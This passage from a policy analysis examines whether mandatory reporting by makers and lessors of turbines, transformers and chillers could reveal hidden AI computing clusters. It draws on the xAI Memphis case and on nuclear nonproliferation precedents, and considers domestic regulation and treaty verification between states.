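| Permit files | No application until January 2025 | Application for a permanent plant in July 2025, none for the temporary turbines |
| Electric utility | Up to 150 MW of expected demand in summer 2024 | About 0.5 MW supplied in July 2025, none to the supercomputer |
| Images from above | At least 18 turbines in August 2024, 35 in March 2025 | 18 turbines in October 2025, 27 in February 2026 |
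| Lessor's statements to investors | Unnamed AI customer in July 2024 | Company-wide totals for early 2026 |
| Supplier report, had one existed | Number, model and address by June 2024 | The same by August 2025, with an update for each delivery |

The company-wide totals come from Solaris Energy Infrastructure's *Form 10-Q* (2026), filed under the lessor's new name. The company's equipment held for lease grew from $1.07 billion to $1.96 billion in the first three months of 2026. Part of the increase came from an acquisition. An analyst could not tell from the balance sheet where any of the machines were.

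### What a supplier report would have changed

A supplier report would have given an accurate count weeks or months before the photographs did, and a capacity figure that did not depend on xAI's consultant. It would not have helped anyone find either site, since xAI had announced both.

A supplier report probably would not have led the authorities to act sooner on xAI's turbines. Mississippi's regulator knew that the turbines were coming and considered them exempt. The US Environmental Protection Agency had taken no action by April 2026, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. A federal judge rejected the exemption argument only on October 30, 2026, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP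 Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling lets the NAACP's suit continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. A disagreement about the law held up enforcement, and more information about the turbines would not have resolved it.

The case also shows that both turbine makers and rental firms would have to report. In July 2024 the rental firm had about $308 million of turbines on order, for delivery through September 2025, and expected to lease them to a range of customers. The turbine maker could have reported those orders early but without a final address, so its reports alone would not have linked the turbines to xAI. The rental firm would have known the address only once it had a customer, so its reports alone would have given much less warning than the three-year wait for a new turbine suggests.

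A turbine lessor that belongs to the cluster's operator has the same interest in secrecy as the operator. Pallone writes that Musk recently spent about $1 billion to acquire the owner of one of the world's largest fleets of mobile gas turbines. In such a case, the only independent evidence would be the original makers' sales records, which would show how many turbines the fleet owner had to account for, but not where they were.

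### New sites with grid power or their own turbines

Supplier reports add the least for a new 100 MW cluster on the grid, because existing sources would normally reveal it before any supplier filed a report. An evader could misdescribe the load, but a government could order utilities to list every new load above 10 MW, then check each one.

The reports would be more useful for identifying the company behind an unfamiliar developer and for checking what the operator has declared. If a report doesn't match the declaration, there might be an innocent explanation, such as an ordinary data center in the same building, but the authority would know what to ask the operator.

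Off-grid gas sites are among the easiest to photograph, and analysts can recognize the turbines' exhaust stacks and air intakes from above. Supplier reports may therefore add less than one might expect for a site with no interconnection request or electricity meter.

The turbines also need gas. A site with a total load of 120 MW would burn about 28 billion Btu a day, based on the environmental groups' figure for the 16 MW model. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that the gas in Memphis came through a main that xAI had built. A government that can compel electric utilities to hand over records can also compel gas suppliers to do so, and a list of new customers that use this much gas would reveal many off-grid clusters without reports from turbine makers.

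However, the people who photographed xAI's turbines already knew where the site was, and a supplier report would likewise tell an authority where to look. Even without a report, a government with access to gas contracts and regular satellite coverage should eventually find most large off-grid sites, so the ease of photographing them is a good argument against the claim that supplier reports matter most for off-grid sites.

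The reply is weaker if the government needs to find the site before the chips arrive. In the earlier timeline, the turbine order came 18 months before groundbreaking, so a supplier's report of the order could be decisive for an authority that wants to inspect a project before it starts running. Most of this advantage disappears if the operator rents existing turbines.

### Converted factories and old connections

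A government with access to every meter may still need supplier reports to find clusters on the grid, because an operator can reuse an industrial connection.

Colossus 1 suggests that evaders can't often hide a large cluster from the utility by reusing an old factory's power connection. xAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory, but in May 2025 the existing substation next door was supplying only 8 MW of the site's 150 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A new substation supplied the rest. Most old factories have connections far too small for a 100 MW cluster, so their new owners would have to ask the utility for more power. The exceptions are smaller clusters that fit within an ordinary factory's supply, and larger ones at the few sites that already used enormous amounts of power.

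For many of those larger sites, direct checks would be simpler than supplier reports. A disused smelter that started drawing 100 MW again would stand out in monthly billing data. A cryptocurrency mine that switched to AI chips might not, but the 137 mines that the US government has counted are few enough to visit. Reports of new cooling equipment would help inspectors decide which to visit first.

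A 10 MW cluster in an ordinary factory is harder to find, because existing sources may show nothing unusual. The operator would still have to obtain about ten large chillers. If the factory's business didn't explain them, a supplier report would give the authority an address it had no reason to suspect from existing sources.

As an invented example, suppose that 400 industrial addresses take delivery of that much cooling equipment in a year, and that two of them hide AI clusters. An analyst might use business records and permits to explain 360 of the lawful orders, leaving 40 addresses, each with a 5% chance of hiding a cluster. That would not justify a penalty, but it could justify a visit, and a domestic government can make 40 visits. A fairly weak lead can therefore be worth having at home.

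The method fails if the building already has suitable cooling. The new operator of an older data center, for example, could replace the computers without ordering any heavy equipment. Utility records, satellite imagery and supplier reports would then all miss the cluster for the same reason, which is the most important shared failure for domestic evaders. Chip purchase records or an inspection inside the building would be much more useful in that situation.

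### Many small sites

Supplier reports are also weak against a company that spreads its chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which an evader trains one model across many networked clusters, each below a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, was planning for a treaty, but a domestic rule with a size threshold would give companies the same reason to split up their chips.

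Such tiny sites would escape both existing sources and supplier reports, but MIRI expects the network to be discovered anyway. The evader would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one, any of whom could report it. MIRI also counts on governments to track chips and inspect suspicious sites. Its methods do not involve equipment suppliers.

The study also suggests that changing the legal definition of a cluster can hinder evaders more than adding another source of information. MIRI proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per site, the amount in 16 H100s. In simulations, this limit nearly doubled the cost of a secret training run and required five times as many sites.

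Supplier reports could help a little more if an evader used fewer, larger sites. A company that wanted 100,000 H100s in clusters of 1,000 would need about 100 sites, each with roughly 1 MW of computing hardware. A single order for a 300-ton chiller could be for a hospital, but 100 such orders from one buyer would stand out. To spot the pattern, an authority would have to add up orders by buyer as well as by address, and trace which buyers share an owner. Even then, some sites would use smaller packaged cooling units that a heavy-equipment rule would not cover.

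### A domestic company's site abroad

If a company builds its cluster in another country, its home government cannot order the utility there to release meter readings or the town to open its permit files. The government can still use satellite imagery, question the company and examine its accounts at home.

A supplier report could add an address for any equipment a domestic maker exports. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, an order for 100 MW of cooling equipment would have made the purpose of the early construction yards much clearer. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot, dry countries may be inside buildings. In that case, a transformer order could provide a capacity figure that a satellite image can't.

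But coverage would be uneven. A US law would miss many foreign turbines unless allied governments passed similar laws. It could also miss transformers or chillers that a local contractor bought from local makers, even if nobody meant to hide the purchase. A supplier might name only the data center developer as the buyer, such as Khazna at Ajman, and not the American company that planned to rent the building. Where the chips need an export license, the application would probably identify the user more directly than the cooling order would.

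### Where supplier reporting is decisive

The obedience threshold from the inspection game gives a way to compare these cases. If existing sources find a share *D* of clusters and deterrence requires a share *T*, supplier reports must reveal at least this share of the missed clusters:

*(T − D) ÷ (1 − D)*

The table assumes that breaking the rule brings a gain three times the penalty, so detection has to reach 75%. The detection rates for existing sources are rough guesses that assume a government uses those sources well.

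| Case | Existing sources find | Missed clusters that suppliers must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New site on the grid | 98% | None |
| Off-grid gas site | 90% | None |
| Site abroad | 60% | 38% |
| Converted factory | 50% | 50% |
| Many small sites | 10% | 72% |

Suppliers have little chance of revealing 72% of the small-site networks. They might reveal 38% of the missed sites abroad if most of the equipment came from countries with reporting laws, but not if the operator bought locally.

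The result is close for converted factories. Supplier reports reveal a missed cluster only if the operator needs new heavy cooling equipment, a seller covered by the law reports its true destination, and the authority picks out that address and visits it. If each of these happens 80% of the time, given the ones before it, the reports reveal about 51% of the missed clusters, which is just enough. At 70% each, they reveal 34%, and detection reaches only 67%.

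Supplier reporting is therefore most likely to be decisive for converted industrial buildings with roughly 10 to 50 MW of computing hardware. These are large enough to need a distinctive amount of cooling, but can be small enough to run on an existing grid connection. The law would have to cover chiller suppliers, equipment lessors and resellers, as well as makers of large transformers and turbines.

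The gain would disappear if evaders could switch cheaply to many small sites. A company that needs tightly networked chips for efficient training may obey the rule rather than pay for thousands of scattered machines and the people to maintain them. Better coverage of factories would not raise the chance of catching a group willing to pay those costs.

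## What nuclear inspectors learned from supplier information

No government has tried supplier reporting for AI clusters, so the closest evidence comes from the search for secret nuclear weapons programs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and most countries must import much of the equipment for making either one. In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) count roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons over fifty years, and say that almost all of them depended heavily on foreign suppliers.

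The IAEA's inspectors needed such leads. Baker reports that an earlier inspection system, which focused on the facilities that states declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In the four cases below, information about purchases helped inspectors understand programs that somebody had already found or suspected. No public account appears to describe a supplier's report leading inspectors to an unknown site.

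### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s Iraq built a secret nuclear program alongside the one it had declared to the IAEA. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms gave them much greater access. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and personnel were worth perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. One factory, which separated uranium with electromagnets, had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors also found European technology for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed.

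According to *Iraq's shop-till-you-drop nuclear program*, UN and IAEA experts first exposed Iraq's work on enrichment and bomb design, then investigated how Iraq had built the program, largely with foreign help. Iraq had to give the IAEA an account of what it had bought. *Preventing Illegal Exports* describes how an IAEA team spent years checking that account against supplier, commerce and intelligence records.

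Sellers' records also survived the war better than the sites did. An IAEA account of the first visit to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, describes direct hits on every important building. Inspectors there had to look for signs of secret work after the buildings and equipment were gone, but sellers in Europe could still have invoices.

Some of those invoices existed before the war, so a government that had collected them might have found the program earlier. But according to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Iraq knew that foreign intelligence agencies looked for patterns in exports, so it reworked its shopping lists until they no longer resembled the originals. It also bought through organizations with civilian-sounding names.

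In 1987 Iraq bought part of H+H Metalform, a German company that made machines for shaping thin-walled metal parts. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how the company then supplied equipment, components and on-site expertise to Iraq's missile and centrifuge programs. A supplier reporting law would have relied on a company that Iraq partly owned to report Iraq's orders. A turbine leasing company owned by an AI cluster's operator has the same conflict of interest.

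### Monitoring Iraq's imports after the war

UN Security Council Resolution 1051, adopted in March 1996, created something close to mandatory supplier reporting for sales to Iraq. Governments had to notify the UN and the IAEA of planned sales of listed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Iraq had to declare the same imports. Inspectors could compare the two sets of notices, investigate any shipment that only one side had reported, and check that the goods were where Iraq said they were.

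This system was stronger than a supplier report alone because it covered both the seller and the buyer. However, it offers little evidence about finding unknown sites. By 1996 inspectors had already uncovered most of the nuclear program, and Iraq was under an embargo, so the system's main purpose was to stop Iraq from rebuilding the program. The inspectors left in December 1998 (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006, *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*), so the full system operated for less than three years. There may have been no secret nuclear site left to find, in which case the lack of discoveries is not evidence of how well the method works.

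### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge program, built a network of foreign suppliers in the 1970s and later used it to sell nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya wanted 10,000 centrifuges, each with about 100 different components, so the network needed about a million parts. Libya also ordered a manufacturing center to make more. If supplier reports can expose a secret project, an order this large should have given them a good chance to do so.

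Intelligence agencies learned of Khan's activities before inspectors did, though slowly. Albright and Hinderstein write that US and other agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by the late 1990s had indications that he was helping Iran and North Korea. Albright, in *Nuclear Black Markets*, judges that Khan nevertheless outwitted Western agencies and governments for most of a career of more than 30 years. Inspectors learned of his 1990 offer to Iraq in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected and they found papers describing the offer at Kamel's farm.

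The IAEA had much less information about Libya. Tarvainen (2009), who headed the agency's nuclear trade unit, recalls in *Unfair Trade* that some states had followed signs of undeclared activity there for some time. The agency itself had detected only weak signs and did not know whether they were important.

In October 2003 US and British intelligence agencies, working with German and Italian authorities, diverted a ship called the *BBC China* to Italy. It was carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya via Dubai. The seizure strengthened existing suspicions enough for governments to act. Pakistan had usually denied US accusations against Khan, and the US had been unwilling or unable to produce enough evidence to change Pakistan's position. After the seizure, Libya cooperated, and Pakistan came under intense pressure and arrested Khan in February 2004. But the US and its allies missed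 many centrifuge parts from Turkey that were on the same ship.

Routine supplier reports might not have exposed the network much earlier, because many suppliers did not know what their products were for. Most of the items found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once, so even an honest supplier could have reported a delivery address in the wrong country. Heavy electrical equipment is harder to reroute than centrifuge parts, but a chiller can still be delivered to a contractor's yard and then moved to a hidden cluster.

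Purchase records were more useful once Iran and Libya were under investigation. Both countries gave the IAEA information about their past imports of sensitive equipment. Albright and Hinderstein say this put the agency in a much better position to judge whether the two were complying with the nonproliferation treaty. Albright and Hinderstein also recommend that states routinely report exports of dual-use goods, even though buyers may lie about the end use. Inspectors would still have a specific claim to check.

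### Voluntary reports of suspicious enquiries

After Libya, the IAEA began to collect information about purchases before a crisis forced anyone to provide it. It set up its trade unit in November 2004 and in 2006 launched an outreach program that works mainly through governments. A company that receives a suspicious enquiry tells its government, which may pass the details to the agency along with information about exports the government has refused. Tarvainen reports that the agency had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007, and that several were already sharing information.

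Participation seems to have stayed limited. In 2014, Marinova again wrote of "several" states passing on enquiries in *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*. An earlier proposal would have had the IAEA's board ask every member state to provide this kind of information voluntarily, but the committee that considered it could not agree on any specific recommendations. The agency doesn't appear to have published how many companies or reports were involved. It promises participating states a high degree of confidentiality, so outsiders can't calculate how often the reports are useful.

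Published accounts of nuclear trade analysis mostly describe checking states' declarations. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes an analyst who checks a state's declarations against public trade databases for differences in quantities, dates and addresses. If something doesn't match, the IAEA can question the state or send inspectors.

Trade information also affects how closely the agency watches a state. *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar, Ayache et al., 2021) explains that analysts use trade information to estimate how quickly a state could produce weapons material, and that this estimate influences the type, intensity and frequency of inspections. An AI authority could likewise pay more attention to a company that had bought enough cooling equipment for a large cluster, even before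 learning where the company would install the equipment.

A single enquiry can reveal a lot if the product is unusual enough. In late 2011 an Iranian trading company used a Chinese commercial website to look for 100,000 ring magnets. Albright and colleagues found that the dimensions matched the magnets in Iran's IR-1 centrifuge, and that the order would have been enough for 50,000 centrifuges. Iran's centrifuge program was already public knowledge, but the enquiry helped to show the scale of its plans.

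The IAEA program can also miss buyers who deceive the seller, because it collects reports of refused exports and unfilled enquiries. Supplier reporting for AI would partly avoid this problem. In 2006, for example, a Chinese manufacturer bought vacuum pumps from a European company's Chinese subsidiary, supposedly for use in China, and sent them to Iran. The subsidiary had no reason to report the enquiry as suspicious. A law that required suppliers to report every completed order would have produced a record of the sale, though with the wrong destination.

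### Specialized parts and general-purpose equipment

Nuclear programs should be easier to detect from their purchases than AI clusters, because more of the equipment is specialized. Albright and colleagues call nuclear purchasing "distinctive and detectable", a description that doesn't fit an order for six ordinary transformers.

| | Centrifuge parts | Large gas turbines | Transformers and chillers |
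|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Fairly few, though ordinary workshops can make some parts | Three companies take most orders for heavy-duty models | Many |
| Lawful buyers | Few | Utilities, industry and some data centers | Utilities, hospitals, factories, offices and data centers |
| On nuclear export control lists | Many are | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| What an order suggests | A possible enrichment plant | A power plant | Almost any large building |

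Export controls already give governments information about exports of specialized goods. According to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, 48 states belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and coordinate their controls on nuclear-related equipment. An exporter of a listed item needs a license and normally has to state who will use the item and for what. Most transformers and chillers need no such license, so an AI authority would have to create both a list of equipment and the paperwork.

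Bayes' rule shows how much the type of equipment matters:

*odds after seeing an order = odds before × (chance that a covert site places such an order ÷ chance that a lawful buyer does)*

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 buyers is hiding something. Suppose also that half of these covert buyers would order magnets with a centrifuge's exact dimensions, but only 1 in 1,000 lawful buyers would. Such an order multiplies the odds that the buyer is covert by 500, which raises the chance from 0.1% to about 33%. If 80% of covert buyers and 20% of lawful ones would order ten large chillers, that order multiplies the odds by only 4 and raises the chance from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

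Analysts can partly make up for this by combining clues. Albright and colleagues recommend watch lists that help governments notice when a country seeks a suspicious combination of goods. In the AI example, suppose the chiller order multiplies the odds by 4, a transformer order multiplies them by 3, and a permit that describes the building as a warehouse multiplies them by 20. Together they multiply the odds by 240, raising the chance from 0.1% to about 19%.

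That calculation is valid only if the clues are independent among lawful buyers, and they may not be. A cold-storage warehouse could show all three clues for the same innocent reason. An evader can also split up its orders, much as Iraq disguised its shopping lists.

The general-purpose equipment in the Khan case is a closer parallel to transformers and chillers than the centrifuge parts are. Libya needed machine tools and furnaces for a planned manufacturing center, and most of them came from Europe. Albright and Hinderstein write that this equipment was not necessarily on control lists but was still good enough to make centrifuges. Libya had received an extensive collection of it by late 2003, before the program ended. Governments had trouble stopping or noticing purchases of such equipment even when the buyer wanted it for a nuclear weapons program.

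### The argument from large turbines

The claim that AI equipment has too many makers to monitor does not apply to large gas turbines, because three companies dominate that market. This may make turbines easier to monitor than centrifuge parts. Khan's network was able to order parts from companies in Malaysia and Turkey that did not understand what they were making, but a small workshop cannot build a large turbine.

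However, even reports from every maker wouldn't show what each turbine is for, because a turbine for a hidden cluster looks the same as one for a town. The argument also applies only to off-grid sites with large new turbines, where reports would mostly give a domestic authority earlier warning of clusters it could find anyway.

### What the nuclear record supports for AI clusters

The nuclear cases support using supplier records to check what an operator has declared. Inspectors checked Iraq's account of its purchases and Syria's explanation for its barite this way, and IAEA analysts now routinely compare declarations with trade data. An AI authority could do the same with records of chiller and transformer deliveries.

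For that purpose it may not need a report on every order. In Iraq, Iran and Libya, the most useful purchase records reached inspectors after they had a reason to ask. A law that made suppliers keep records of end users and delivery addresses, and hand them over on request, would provide much of the same help. It would not produce a lead about a converted factory that nobody suspected, where routine reporting looked most likely to be decisive in catching a domestic evader. No nuclear precedent shows routine reporting working in that case, so the argument for it depends on what a cluster hidden in such a factory would have to buy.

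The lack of a precedent is only weak evidence against the idea. Intelligence agencies rarely explain how a case began, so some of their early suspicions about Khan could have come from suppliers. A domestic AI regulator could also have a legal right to see every relevant order in the country and enough inspectors to visit dozens of addresses, which no nuclear authority has had.

Baker found no known major failures where states had accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). States that have accepted it also make fuller declarations and accept more inspections, and the agency uses satellite imagery alongside trade information. Nobody has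 published a way to separate the effect of trade information from the effects of everything else.

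## States under a treaty: who controls the records

Unlike a company, a government that hides an AI cluster from other treaty parties can leave the building out of the permit files, tell a utility to record the cluster as an aluminum smelter, and order a transformer factory to remove a sale from its books. But it cannot alter the images that other countries' satellites take or the records that foreign suppliers keep in their own countries.

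A state under a treaty can falsify utility records and permits, so supplier reports may add more than they do domestically if the state doesn't control the suppliers. If the state's own companies make the equipment, their reports are no more reliable than the utility's. One government then controls all the records, so a cluster missing from one set is likely to be missing from the others.

Suppose that satellites and foreign intelligence find 60% of covert clusters. If suppliers controlled by the suspected state reveal 2% of the remaining clusters, their reports raise detection by 0.8 percentage points. If suppliers outside its influence reveal 40% of the remaining clusters, detection rises by 16 points.

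### What a state can falsify

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that detection methods differ in how much help they need from the suspected state. Satellites need none, drones and aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, and power monitoring needs cooperation from its utilities. A treaty could oblige a state to hand over meter readings, but other parties would still have to decide whether to believe them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

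False records have to agree with one another. A building that the utility lists as a smelter should also receive ore and ship aluminum. Each company that joins the deception adds people who could expose it.

Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about evasion in general. They treat supplier information as a supplement to six main approaches, which include monitoring devices on chips, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. For each of the six, they could outline a plausible defense against every evasion tactic they identified. But they add that trying to evade a supplementary method may be detected by one of these stronger ones. For example, a state that sets up a front company to buy chillers involves more people whom whistleblower programs and foreign spies could reach.

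To see how much this might matter, suppose that hiding the purchases requires 50 more people to know about the project, and that each independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing it:

*1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%*

That would be a large gain from a source that never produced a useful report. However, a state can choose people it trusts and watch them, so the true figure could be much lower. Also, most workers at a transformer factory would have nothing to expose, because a transformer for a secret cluster looks like any other. The argument is strongest for people who learn that something is wrong, such as a sales manager who has to falsify an address.

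### How large a covert project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out a hidden one and say that the effect of concealment needs more study.

Koopmanschap and Barten also derive a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They start with the chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a particular company: 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these, which would leave at most about a million chips worldwide for a hidden cluster.

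The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing China could divert to a covert project. The estimate supports the group's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries carry out their plans competently. The group gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

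The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million before accounting for the chance of detection, and one branch of the scenario uses 500,000. The table converts these figures to power using the chips at two existing sites, Huawei's Horinger campus and the more efficient Stargate Abilene.

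| Covert project, in H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Power with chips like Horinger's | Power with chips like Abilene's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 420 MW | 170 MW |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 1,040 MW | 420 MW |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 3,100 MW | 1,250 MW |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 5,800 MW | 2,300 MW |

Three more years of chip improvements could cut these figures to about a quarter. Even then, a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw at least 100 MW, enough to need large transformers and a great deal of cooling equipment.

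The estimate is uncertain. Group members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they say further research could significantly improve the analysis. One member thinks other countries would very probably detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents eventually, but is less sure they would without better verification technology.

Supplier reports could bring a state closer to "unambiguous evidence." The United States might have suspicious images of a site but be unable to show what it was. An independent record of 100 large chillers delivered there would strengthen its accusation, though it would not prove that the building contained AI chips.

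### A state that makes its own equipment

China is the most important example. Its companies make transformers and generators for domestic use and export, and Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that US data centers rely on Chinese manufacturing for key components. A covert project there could therefore buy most of what it needed from companies the government can instruct.

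Foreign suppliers would have only limited records of the equipment going into Chinese AI clusters. The three companies that dominate the market for large gas turbines are American, German and Japanese, so an order for one of their machines would leave a record abroad. But China could use grid power or other generators instead. Foreign companies also sell parts to Chinese equipment makers, but their records would normally show a sale to a factory, not the site that received the finished equipment. Staff at foreign-owned factories in China might know the site, but they and the factories' records are subject to Chinese law.

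China's lawful construction would also hide the extra equipment. In June 2026, China was drafting a five-year plan to spend about $295 billion on a national network of AI data centers, using 80% domestic technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). At a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 10 GW, though costs in China may differ. A covert 500 MW project would add only about 5% to the equipment needed.

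A state could have the equipment delivered to a declared site and then move it. The supplier's report would be accurate on the day of delivery, and satellite images would show a site that was supposed to be there. To catch this, inspectors would have to count the machines at the site and compare their serial numbers with the maker's list. The state could defeat that check too if it persuaded the maker to leave some machines off the list.

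The scenario's worst case is a covert Chinese cluster built under a hydroelectric dam. The dam could supply power without a utility meter, and river water could carry away much of the heat. The project would still need small transformers and pumps, but Chinese factories could provide both, so foreign suppliers would probably have nothing to report.

Other countries would therefore have to rely on satellites, informants and electronic spying. IFP, a US think tank, recommended in 2026 that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without another country's help. A stolen order book from a Chinese transformer maker could be very useful to those agencies, but they couldn't get one through a reporting law.

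### A state that imports its equipment

When a state buys transformers and chillers abroad, the maker has records that the state cannot edit. The maker knows what it sold, when, and where it shipped the equipment. If it also sends technicians to install or repair the equipment, they will know where it ended up.

The state has several ways around this. It can buy from a friendly country, build up a stock, order through its national utility, or remove equipment from an old factory. The supplier reports reveal a cluster that other sources miss only if four things happen:

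- the project needs new heavy equipment from abroad
- the equipment comes from a country that collects reports and shares them
- the report leads to the true site
- the other parties notice the site and can investigate it

If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the reports reveal 41% of the missed clusters. At 70% each, they reveal only 24%. The second condition is probably the easiest to block, because a state can choose its seller. A treaty that covered makers in only some countries would encourage cheaters to buy elsewhere.

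The seller's independence therefore matters more than its nationality. If an ally of China bought Chinese transformers, the sales records would be held abroad, but the United States might not trust them. China might also doubt a South Korean or Mexican maker's report of a sale to the United States.

This would create an imbalance in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which the United States and China would lead. The United States imports most of its power transformers, so if every country honestly shared its manufacturers' export records, China could learn more about American construction than the United States could learn about Chinese construction. The August 2026 executive order restricting purchases of some foreign-made grid equipment could leave Chinese manufacturers with fewer American sales to report, although manufacturers in other countries could still report theirs.

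### A state that hosts foreign-built sites

Some states host data centers that foreign companies design, equip and run. Other governments normally know where these sites are, so supplier reports would rarely be the first evidence of them. Each operator knows how much computing equipment it has installed, and its suppliers know what they delivered.

Supplier reports could be more useful if the site later changed. A host government might build an annex for its own chips or take over part of the campus. The reports would show that the site had grown if the government bought more transformers and chillers from the original suppliers, but not if it used a local contractor and local equipment.

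A treaty party might also hide a cluster in another country, or rent computing from a state that hadn't joined the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their equipment or territory. If either failed to report something it should have noticed, the other parties could treat this as a sign of complicity. Supplier records could help show who bought the equipment and who received it.

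Governments could also require the foreign operator to file reports. The US AI Diffusion Framework of 2025 would have required data center providers to track their advanced chips worldwide and report on them regularly, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The US government rescinded the framework, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank. Such a rule would reveal the computing capacity of a foreign-run site more directly than transformer deliveries would. Supplier reports would then be used to check the operator's reports.

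The table sets out the main differences between these states.

| State | What foreign suppliers would see | Easiest way around their reports |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its own equipment | A few large turbines and some parts sold to factories | Buy everything at home |
| Imports its equipment | Most large transformers and chillers, with a delivery address | Buy from a friendly country or redirect the delivery |
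| Hosts foreign-built sites | Nearly all the original equipment, and often its installation | Expand the site with local equipment |

### Equipment bought before the treaty

A state that expects a treaty can build its covert cluster before the treaty takes effect. A rule that covers only new orders would then miss all of that cluster's equipment.

This is a serious gap because Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden clusters matter most when a treaty begins. If the treaty tracks every new chip to a monitored site, the remaining danger comes from chips that existed before it began. Reports on new transformer orders would be useful mainly if the chip controls failed, or if the state had hidden chips but not yet built a place to run them.

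Existing chips are already hard to account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and news investigations pointed to nearly 300,000, so the rest of the smuggling in the median estimate probably went undetected.

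The median amount would draw 660 MW, at roughly 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Whoever runs these chips has presumably already found power and cooling for them, perhaps often in ordinary commercial data centers. New supplier reports would not reveal power and cooling equipment that was already bought, but records of past sales might reveal some of it.

Because large transformers have long lead times, a state that wanted a covert cluster running when a treaty takes effect would have to order them about three years earlier. Sales records for the previous five years would cover that order, even if delivery took somewhat longer.

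Past records from independent foreign makers are also useful because the buyer had less reason to lie about the delivery site if it was not yet trying to deceive treaty inspectors. In Iraq's case, sellers' records in Europe outlasted many of the nuclear buildings. But a company may have discarded its old invoices, and the buyer may have moved the equipment. Requiring suppliers to preserve sales records now would protect evidence for a treaty that governments have not yet negotiated.

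Building at unusual sites such as the seabed would involve a few specialist shipyards and cable-laying ships, but Teague and colleagues note that monitoring would not detect work finished before the monitoring began.

Even good records could produce more leads than inspectors could check. Suppose foreign equipment makers list deliveries to 600 addresses in one state over five years. Analysts match 540 of them to declared data centers, power stations and factories, leaving 60, one of which hides a cluster. A domestic regulator could visit all 60, but a treaty might allow inspectors far fewer visits. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. With seven random visits a year, inspectors would have a 12% chance of finding the cluster in the first year.

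A lead that is good enough at home may therefore be too weak under a treaty. Analysts would need to narrow the list with satellite images and intelligence before asking for an inspection.

### Checking declarations against deliveries

Inspectors could also use supplier records to check a state's declared clusters. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might hide an undeclared cluster inside a known AI data center. Inspectors would already have a reason to visit such a building and would not need to search the rest of the country.

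Suppose a state declares a site with 50 MW of computing hardware, which needs about 63 MVA of transformer capacity. If a foreign transformer maker's records show that it delivered 126 MVA, there are at least two explanations. The site may have a complete spare set of transformers, or it may contain another 50 MW of computing that the state did not declare.

Inspectors could ask to see how the transformers are connected and whether there are enough chillers for 100 MW. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting data centers during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. Supplier records could tell inspectors which buildings to examine most closely.

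A comparison of national totals would be much less precise. A state that declares 1,000 MW of computing would need between about 1,260 and 2,530 MVA of transformers, depending on how many spares it buys. A hidden 100 MW cluster would need at least 126 MVA. The uncertainty about spares is ten times as large, so the totals could agree even if the state was hiding a cluster of that size.

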